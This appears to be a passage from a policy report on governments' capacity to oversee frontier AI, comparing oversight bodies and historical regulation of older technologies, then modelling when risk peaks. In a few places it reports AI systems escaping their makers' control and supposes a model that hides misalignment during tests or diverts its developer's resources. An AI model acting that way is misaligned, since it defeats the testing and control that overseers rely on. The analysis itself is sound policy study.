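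The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice give the office a safety report around the time they release a model. If a company keeps its most capable model in-house to speed up its own research, the office may therefore learn little about it, even though it could be the most dangerous model in existence.

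China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can keep a generative AI service from the public, a power that none of the three Western bodies has. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register each service before offering it to the Chinese public, and by March 2025 the administration had registered 346 services. A 2024 technical standard specifies that companies test with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and officials have also questioned models directly. Most of this testing concerns politically forbidden content, along with discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so a model could pass easily and still be able to evade human control. To screen for such dangers, China would mainly need to change what its existing procedure tests for. Chinese institutions with more interest in catastrophic risks formed the China AI Safety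 and Development Association in 2025, but it is a network of research groups, not a regulator.

### How much more Britain spends than the United States

Estimates put the British institute's budget at about eight to ten times the American centre's. Official figures give a ratio of eight or nine, depending on the year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the British institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years.

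Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, nine times the American figure, and £60 million is about $80 million, eight times that figure.

Those sums exclude the additional £120 million that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute four days before the October budget. If the government spread this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year in total, about 13 times CAISSI's present allocation.

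Before October, the British government planned a small cut. The £60 million was 9% below the previous year, and DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only what £55 million bought in 2025/26. The government had planned to keep its testing capacity roughly level for four years, but it changed that plan within a year. During that year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and ministers were under pressure to act.

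The British government is also relying on AI companies for some of its resources. The same package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

### Why governments struggle to hire

AI companies most want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers that year commonly started at around $300,000. The top salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American federal office workers, was $195,200. CAISI's entire yearly allocation would cover 18 people at OpenAI's advertised salary.

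Britain pays the institute's researchers far more than its civil service normally would, though it does not match company pay. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the American ceiling. At the highest grade, a researcher received a base salary of about £69,000 and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000. The allowance let the institute more than double a salary without changing the pay of other civil servants at the same grade.

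Pay was only part of what attracted staff. The taskforce had £100 million in its first year and a chairman from the technology industry, Ian Hogarth, who could recruit through personal contacts. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI early on, which made it easier to persuade others to join. The institute also lets staff test unreleased models from several rival companies, which no AI company can offer. If the companies stopped sharing their models, the institute would lose some of its appeal and soon lose staff as well. DSIT has since added an office to recruit AI specialists into government.

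American legislators have considered similar changes. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would let the centre hire "critical technical experts" at higher pay, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A separate bill before the House science committee would limit how many such experts the centre could employ. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

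### The reporting rule the United States abandoned

The United States came close to giving the Commerce Department a permanent legal right to information about frontier AI. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report to the department. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule requiring regular reports.

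The rule would have covered very large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that the state laws later adopted. Every quarter, a company would have told the bureau about any training run of that size that was under way or planned to start within six months. It would then have answered questions about how it protected the model from theft, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it had done in safety tests. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

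President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and the bureau never finished the rule. Even if finished, the rule might not have survived a company's challenge in court. Critics doubted that a law about defence production could justify a standing duty to report on commercial software.

The rule would have given the government months of warning, though not the power to stop a training run. With six months' notice, a testing body could hire specialists, reserve computing time and prepare tests for the new model's likely abilities. The later state laws do not require companies to announce training runs in advance, so CAISI learns only what companies choose to tell it. Advance notice would have been especially valuable to a body with $10 million a year because it costs the government almost nothing.

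### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI became more important during 2026 but also weaker. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and CAISSI has a part in that testing. By then it was already on its second director of the year, because the Commerce Department had dismissed the first within days of hiring them in April. The second resigned after a few months. As of early November, CAISSI had no permanent director and the head of NIST was running it as well, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

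The centre also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems. In August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

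Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving to the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

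Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, or let politics decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. The halt in publishing makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed CAISSI's findings if they stay inside government. The federal road safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash-test results, so anyone can check whether officials have favored a manufacturer.

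Others reply that a small unit deep inside the Commerce Department was easy to ignore, and that a place near the president could bring it prominence and money. Britain offers some support. According to Computer Weekly, the government announced in July that the AI Security Institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Three months later the institute received its extra £120 million, though the security incidents may explain the money better than the move does. The British institute also kept its technical staff and continued to publish, while CAISSI moved closer to the president with no permanent director and no public record of its recent work. Trump has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, but the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

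The centre may still be testing models well but keeping the results secret, in which case the government's own ability to learn about AI may have fallen less than the public record suggests. Some findings should be secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps build a weapon would help someone build one. But secrecy would still deprive Congress, the states and allied governments of information they once had, and the repeated changes of director have probably disrupted the work.

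### Proposals to make CAISSI permanent

The Commerce Department created CAISSI by its own choice, and no statute of its own protects the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, which would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, saying the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more than $20 million.

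The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years, plus any fees from licensing the auditors who check AI companies. Developers would send the centre their audit results and reports of serious incidents. A budget of $20 million would be a quarter of the British institute's planned £60 million, while $100 million would be somewhat more than £60 million, though probably less than the institute will have with the new money.

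An authorisation lets Congress spend up to a certain amount, but a separate appropriations law sets how much the centre receives. The June draft would also end the centre's authority three years after enactment. If the president signed such a law in July 2027, the centre would lose its powers in July 2030 unless Congress renewed them, which on many forecasts is about when it would need them most. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law written for older technology, but it would also give opponents a chance to close the centre by doing nothing.

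### Whether capacity is rising or falling

Overall, Western oversight bodies are stronger than they were in 2023, when none had tested an unreleased model under a lasting agreement. Britain has built a skilled testing institute, and the EU now has real power over developers. Both gains have lasted through changes in the technology and, in Britain's case, a change of government.

American oversight capacity has not improved steadily. The federal government expanded it in 2023 and 2024, lost its planned reporting rule in January 2025, and lost much of its oversight leadership and openness in 2026. Funding stayed at $10 million throughout. Over the same period, AI companies went from selling chatbots to selling agents that act on their own, which take longer to test and can go wrong in more ways. CAISI's staff may have made some tests cheaper by using AI themselves, but those savings are unlikely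 to have kept up. Relative to the models it has to test, CAISI is almost certainly weaker than it was two years ago.

The decline matters more than CAISI's size suggests, because most leading developers are American. The British institute can test their models and warn the US government of what it finds, but it cannot restrain a company in California. The European AI Office can keep a model off the European market, but the company could still use it in the United States.

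Political decisions caused the American decline and could quickly reverse it. A unanimous committee vote and the largest AI developer's call for more CAISI funding suggest that few people openly oppose the center. Funding would be easier to restore than the technical team, and researchers who have watched one director leave within days and another within months may want more than a higher salary before they join.

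## Whether oversight of earlier technologies improved after they arrived

AI oversight bodies are too new to show whether governments get better at overseeing a technology after it arrives, but older technologies have longer records. In the United States, oversight of steamboats, aircraft, medicines and nuclear power was weak at first and improved over decades, usually with disasters in the meantime. Oversight of genetic engineering began within three years of its arrival, before the technology had hurt anybody.

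### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816. About 230 American steamboats blew up over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress took up the problem after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, and again in 1830 after another near Memphis killed about 60, but it passed no safety law either time.

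Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew why boilers exploded. According to one popular theory, the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen caught fire. In 1830 the Treasury Secretary sent out two investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them and said it was none of the government's business. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. Their report reached Congress in 1836 and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress ignored it.

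On 25 April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed its first boiler law that summer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the law as nearly useless. Inspectors earned their income from $5 fees paid by the owners of the boats they inspected, and the law did not specify what they should check. It did make negligent crews liable for manslaughter, but The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts only 18 prosecutions in ten years, nine of which ended in convictions, mostly with fines.

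A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service at the government's expense. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could license engineers and order repairs at any time. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case so crews could not tamper with it. A committee in Philadelphia had recommended the same device in 1817.

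The historian John Burke told this story in 1966 as one of an unregulated industry failing until enlightened regulation replaced it. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi object that travel was getting safer all along. Their yearly estimates for the western rivers, grouped into periods, give these averages:

| Period | Travel per year (million person-miles) | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per year |
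|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first law | 397 | 2.3 | 87 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 776 | 1.0 | 63 |
| 1848–52, before the second law | 1,699 | 0.8 | 180 |
| 1853–60, after the second law | 2,594 | 0.2 | 72 |

The explosion rate more than halved around the time of the first law, but it was already falling, and Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the law made a difference. The second law did reduce explosions, which were about 60% rarer between 1853 and 1860 than the earlier trend predicted. Better pumps and gauges spread at about the same time and may explain part of the difference.

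Burke still has a point, because travel grew so fast in the 1840s that deaths nearly tripled even as the rate of explosions per mile fell. A regulator who looked only at the rate would have thought the problem was going away without intervention.

### Aviation

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and for over two decades afterwards Americans needed no federal licence to fly a plane or sell seats in one. USPS's *Airmail pilots faced dangerous conditions* (2016) records that 32 airmail pilots died between 1918 and 1927. Pilots made 6,500 forced landings in the airmail service's first five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants, Carried U.S. Mail* (1993).

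Unlike the steamboat owners, aviation companies wanted regulation, because they could not get insurance or persuade the public to fly. Several bills had still failed by 1925, when President Coolidge asked a banker friend, Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* recounts that Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act the next year. It required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce air traffic rules, and also to promote the industry.

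Oversight then improved and later fell behind again. After crashes killed a famous football coach in 1931 and a senator in 1935, Congress created an independent aviation authority in 1938. FAA's *Brief History* explains that President Roosevelt returned most of its work to the Commerce Department two years later. By the mid-1950s air traffic had more than doubled since the war, but the regulator's budget had fallen, and its radar covered only the areas around large airports. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reports 80 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955.

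On 30 June 1956, two large airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both planes were at 21,000 feet and were expected to reach the same line on the map at 10:31, but the rules did not require a warning. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That August, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA, three months after a senator introduced the bill to create it.

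Flying has since become far safer. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* gives 44 deaths per 100 million aircraft-miles in 1960, 5.4 in 1970 and 0.8 in 1990, though single years can depart from the trend (the figure for 1985 is 14.5). *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) reports that, worldwide, one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulation was not the only cause, since jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced. *Airline Safety*, a statistical study, found that the risk of death on a flight with a major American airline fell tenfold between the early 1960s and 1977–86, but that travel would probably have become safer still if Congress had not opened the market to new airlines in 1978.

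### Medicines

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 regulated what companies put on their labels but did not require them to test their products. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then shipped it across the country. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

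The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the bottles. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the agency could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to act.

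A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. It passed in June 1938 with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it. In the early 1960s, that requirement helped keep thalidomide off the US market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety until it gave up seeking approval in 1962. The FDA still found 17 affected American births, which occurred partly because the company had been allowed to give doctors samples as an experimental drug.

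The near miss pushed another stalled bill through Congress. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. The 1962 amendments made companies wait for approval, required evidence that a drug works, and gave the agency more control over trials. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes much of the agency's strength to its own officials. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of the book, describes how they took opportunities to extend their influence. On this account, the disasters led to stronger oversight because FDA officials already knew what powers they wanted.

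### Nuclear power

Congress regulated nuclear power before there was an industry. It created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in 1954 it let private companies build reactors under licence from the commission. The first large civilian plant opened in 1957. But the commission also had to promote nuclear power, and critics accused it of putting promotion ahead of regulation.

In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission's own researchers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work if a reactor lost its water, and outside scientists forced those doubts into the open at hearings that lasted more than a year. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave responsibility for safety to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

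Four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential inquiry concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. The NRC tightened its rules on equipment and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s.

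Deaths are a poor measure of whether the split worked, because no member of the public is known to have died of radiation from an accident at a commercial American plant, either before the split or after it. Three operators did die in 1961, in an accident at an experimental army reactor.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could cut a gene out of one organism and make it work in a bacterium. Other biologists worried that somebody might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on conditions for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines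 in June 1976. The guidelines required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments and banned a few altogether.

The NIH guidelines were not law and bound only laboratories with federal funding. Bills to extend them to companies failed in Congress, but most companies followed them anyway. As experiments continued without harm, the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978.

This kind of research has caused no known epidemic, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the organisms proved much less dangerous than biologists had feared. The episode does show that a government can impose precautions on a new technology within three years and loosen them once it knows more.

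### How long it took

Any start date is partly arbitrary, but each lag here starts at the technology's first successful use. The lag to the first federal rules is counted separately from the lag to the first federal rules that appear to have worked.

| Technology | First successful use | First federal rules | Lag | Rules that worked | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1838 | 31 years | 1852 | 45 years |
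| Aviation | 1903 | 1926 | 23 years | 1958 | 55 years |
| Medicines | No clear date | 1906 | – | 1938 for safety, 1962 for effectiveness | 32 and 56 years after the first law |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1954 | None | 1974, with major repairs after 1979 | 17 to about 23 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976 | 3 years | 1976, if the rules mattered | 3 years |

Counting from the first death shortens the steamboat lags by nine years and the aviation lags by five. Aviation arguably had rules that worked from 1926, since licensing surely grounded some bad pilots and planes. Even so, passing a first law was often easier than passing one that worked. A working law came 14 years after the first one for steamboats and 32 years after the first one for medicines. The EU AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI are first laws, and these precedents give no assurance that they will work.

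### What made oversight better

The explosion of the steamboat Moselle, the sulfanilamide poisonings and the Grand Canyon air collision were each soon followed by a major law. Each disaster killed between 100 and 150 people, enough to shock the country but far too few to damage it. Deaths alone did not make Congress act, however. It did nothing about boilers after the explosions of 1824 and 1830, and it left the drug bill unpassed while another medicine, dinitrophenol, was killing and blinding people. In all three cases where a law followed, someone had already drafted a bill or a detailed plan. For example, the Senate had passed a steamboat bill three months before the Moselle exploded.

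Congress could also rush through a bad AI bill, as it did with steamboats in 1838. It had another chance to regulate steamboats because later explosions were no worse than earlier ones.

Steamboat regulators had time to learn partly because the engines changed little. According to Langlois and colleagues, the western steamboat engine had reached its lasting form by the end of the 1830s, and later improvements were small, so an inspector who understood boilers in 1852 still understood them in 1860. Aviation changed faster, and its regulator fell behind in the 1950s. Controllers were marking aircraft positions on slips of paper while the first passenger jets flew at 480 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of the propeller planes they were used to.

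People outside the industry often supplied the knowledge that oversight needed. The Franklin Institute explained why boilers exploded, the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison in the elixir, and independent scientists challenged the Atomic Energy Commission over emergency cooling. Insurers also helped. Design World recounts that a company founded after the steamboat Sultana exploded in 1865 inspected the boilers it insured, so it had a financial reason to find faults. Progress was still slow. A boiler explosion in a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, half a century after Congress had regulated passenger steamboats.

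### Cases that run the other way

Oversight of financial derivatives weakened as the market grew. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. Banks began trading them privately on a large scale in the 1980s. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether this private market needed more regulation. The Treasury Secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected, and Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from issuing new rules.

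That autumn Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 firms to rescue it. Congress nevertheless loosened the rules in December 2000, exempting most private derivatives from federal oversight and overriding some state laws that might have applied. The face value of these contracts worldwide then grew about sevenfold, to more than $670 trillion in June 2008. Three months later the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on derivatives tied to mortgages, and the government eventually committed about $180 billion to saving it. Congress brought most of the market under regulation in 2010, 29 years after the first well-known swap.

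Experts still dispute how much the 2000 law contributed to the financial crisis. The official inquiry called it a key turning point, while dissenting members put more blame on housing policy or a worldwide credit bubble. Either way, the case weakens the argument that experience improves oversight. The government had some of the world's best financial experts, and most of them argued for less regulation. Congress also learned very little from a near disaster that somebody else paid to clean up.

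Nuclear power raises the opposite worry, that regulators who learn to prevent accidents can do harm in the process. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Critics say its rules made plants so expensive that utilities burned more coal instead. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and that nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. If stricter rules led utilities to use coal in place of much nuclear power, the rules probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

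The rules are only part of the explanation, however. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing was expensive. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety regulation accounted for only some of the rise in construction costs. There is a similar argument about medicines, where the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market. A stronger regulator is therefore not always better, and an AI regulator could likewise do harm if it blocked useful models along with dangerous ones.

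### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Writers on regulation remember the technologies that ended up under a respected agency, which makes improvement in oversight look more common than it is. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) notes that scholars now commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises and tragedies. Nobody has an equally good list of tragedies after which no law was passed.

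Leaded petrol would belong on that list for most of its history. Workers making the additive died in 1924, and the government convened experts the next year but let sales continue. The United States did not fully ban leaded petrol in ordinary cars until 1996. Asbestos is similar. The federal government banned most uses in 1989, a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and a new ban on the main remaining type came only in 2024. Both substances did their damage slowly and out of sight, so no single disaster like the Moselle forced a vote.

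Restricting the comparison to the United States makes the lags look longer than they had to be. When the Franklin Institute was testing boilers in the 1830s, French law already required a safety device on every steamboat, according to Invention & Technology. In 1925 the United States was one of the few countries without a national policy on civil aviation, as Downs points out. American politics caused some of the delay. A handful of cases can't give a reliable average for how long oversight takes to improve, but they show that improvement is possible and not automatic.

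### How far the comparison carries to AI

Accidents with older technologies did limited damage, which left governments able to improve their laws afterwards. A boiler explosion could kill everyone on a steamboat, and more than 230 boats exploded before the United States had a law that worked. After a loss of control over AI, governments might not have another chance to improve the law.

Smaller AI failures could still teach governments something, and the security incidents of 2026 have already had some influence on ministers and legislators. Whether that is enough depends on whether the small failures resemble the large one. Small boiler explosions resembled large ones because the same fault that killed five people could also kill 150. But a misaligned model might behave well in every minor test because it detected that misbehaving would not yet succeed. Its record would then give overseers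 no warning, much as airline regulators in early 1956 had never seen two large airliners collide. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation had nevertheless warned that February, four months before the Grand Canyon collision, that no greater evil than such a crash could befall aviation.

Speed is another difference between these cases and AI. In four of the five cases, Congress took at least 17 years to produce rules that worked, far longer than the period of first arrival is likely to last. AI evaluators may also never get to work with a stable design for decades, as steamboat inspectors did. These histories support the view that oversight is weak early on, but they give much less support to the view that a pause of a few years would make it strong.

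Recombinant DNA is the most hopeful precedent, because the precautions came first. But the biologists of 1974 had advantages that AI researchers lack. They were few, most worked at universities, and the NIH could withdraw their grants. They had little to lose by waiting, since nobody was selling a product. Berg wrote in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar would be harder to hold now, because many scientists work for private companies and are less free to speak their minds. Frontier AI developers are private companies, and none depends on a government grant.

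## How oversight could improve after arrival

Oversight of most older technologies took decades to improve. People who expect faster improvement with AI are counting on four steps. The visible effects of AI worry the public, public worry brings money and laws, practice makes overseers more skilled, and shared knowledge of the danger makes it easier for companies and countries to hold back together. If each step had a 70% chance once the one before it had succeeded, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time. Oversight could still improve somewhat if only the last step failed.

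### What each step needs

Public pressure can improve oversight only if people see what AI is doing and connect the harm to AI while there is still time to act. If a misaligned model hides its aims, people won't see the danger. They may also worry about something other than catastrophe, such as electricity bills. And if AI is curing diseases and raising incomes, voters may object more to restricting it than to leaving it unrestricted.

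Public concern then has to last until a law passes, or someone has to have a proposal ready. The EU AI Act took more than five years, and few public alarms would last that long. Disasters involving older technologies changed American law quickly because a bill or a detailed plan already existed.

Overseers can gain skill by learning from incidents, but only if somebody notices the incidents and somebody outside the company gets the records. The findings then have to reach the people who design tests, and the same weakness has to matter in the next model. The people who learned the lesson also have to stay, which is hard at an agency that loses two directors in a year.

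To coordinate, rivals must believe the same evidence and know that the others believe it too. A published test that anyone can repeat helps more with this than a secret briefing. But evidence that a model is dangerous can also show that it is powerful. If a government learns that a model can break into almost any computer, it has a reason to agree on limits with its rivals, but also a reason to get the model before they do.

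### When the danger peaks

Even if this chain works, it takes time, so much depends on when the danger is greatest. Owen Cotton-Barratt considers this in terms of a "safety tax", the amount developers have to invest to keep a given level of AI safe. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for the first AI that matches people in general ability, to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then to fall.

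The tax starts low because an AI about as clever as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build a power base, and running a rival AI laboratory in secret would take an enormous amount of computing power. It could try to use its developer's resources for its own ends, but the developer would be watching for this and could switch it off.

The extra work needed to make AI safe will eventually decrease because people, and the AI systems helping them, will have learned how to build safe minds. The first safe designs may need a lot of supervision. Later ones might be built so that most of their thinking is safe, and need much less.

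In between, AI may automate some kinds of research well and others badly. Cotton-Barratt suspects that research into making AI more capable will be easier to automate than research into making it safe, because progress in capability is easier to measure. Safety research could instead turn out to be easier to automate, but the period would still be dangerous because nobody would know that in advance. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. For example, the tax might stay high if superintelligent AI remained poor at questions whose answers nobody can check, which may include whether a new design is safe.

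On this view, risk would peak after transformative AI starts to arrive, because AI with roughly human abilities would probably be enough to transform society. The gap may be short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take a year and a half at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. A government would then have a year or two to improve its oversight before the most dangerous models appeared. Cotton-Barratt advises using the time before the peak to prepare for coordination, without neglecting the smaller risk from early systems, which nobody can deal with afterwards.

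The fall after the peak depends on safety research working. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to cap that risk at roughly 1% a month, but a foreign rival will catch up if the delay exceeds 12 months.

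Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip devoted to safety research, each halving takes about three months, and the whole task takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only a little over half as productive as Gan assumes, it would use up all 30 months and leave no computing power for building the model. If it were any less productive, no regulator could meet both the cap and the deadline. The inputs are forecasters' judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

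Gan also separates two sources of danger. One comes from having a model in use and grows every month. The other comes from each step up to a stronger model. Slowing down increases the first and leaves the second unchanged, so a delay makes people safer only if they use it to improve safety research or oversight.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

A more general argument for improvement comes from economics. Pollution in many countries rose as they industrialised and fell as they became rich enough to pay for clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether the risk of human extinction could follow the same path, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Their formula for the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per year, is:

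δ = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky production methods. The exponent α sets how fast better technology raises the hazard, β sets how fast giving up consumption lowers it, and k is a constant.

With the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation (α = 1, β = 2 and k = 0.00012), a society that doubles its technology from 10 to 20 has these options, among others:

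| Technology | Share consumed | Consumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0.12% |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0.24% |
| 20 | 71% | 14.1 | 0.12% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.06% |

If a society's potential consumption doubles and it consumes everything, its hazard also doubles. If it gives up 29% of that potential consumption for safety, it still consumes 41% more than before and is no less safe. If it spends the whole gain on safety, its consumption stays the same and its hazard halves.

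Which option a society prefers depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which the model represents with a number, γ. At the simulation's value of 1.5, doubling consumption cuts the value of one more unit to about 35% of what it was. Life also becomes more pleasant as people get richer, so survival is worth more. A society therefore consumes everything and lets the hazard rise while it is poor, then gives up more and more consumption for safety as it gets richer.

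In the simulation, which begins in 1949, technology grows by 2% a year, and at first the hazard grows at the same rate. The hazard is about 0.1% a year in the 2020s and peaks at about 0.18% around 2050, when the society starts paying for safety. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 onward is about 65%.

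This optimistic result depends on the assumptions. If γ is 1 or less, people value extra consumption so much that the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If β is no greater than α, a society cannot lower the hazard even by spending all its gains on safety. It would have to keep getting poorer to do so. Growth also has to continue, because a society that stops growing faces the same hazard forever.

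A *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad gives an objection to the first version of the model, from 2020. Consumption drove the risk in that version, but in reality new technology probably does. The 2024 version largely meets this objection because its hazard rises with technology.

The bigger difficulty in applying the model to AI oversight is that it assumes a single planner who runs the society, knows the hazard exactly and changes policy as soon as it becomes worthwhile. No legislature has to agree, no company lobbies and no agency has to hire. The model therefore cannot show whether real governments can respond in time, which is the question in dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their results.

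Delay matters more when the risk grows faster. In the model, the hazard rises by 2% a year, so if the planner acted five years late, it would be only about 10% above its intended peak. If AI made the hazard double every year, the same delay would multiply it by 32. The model is therefore most reassuring about dangers that grow slowly.

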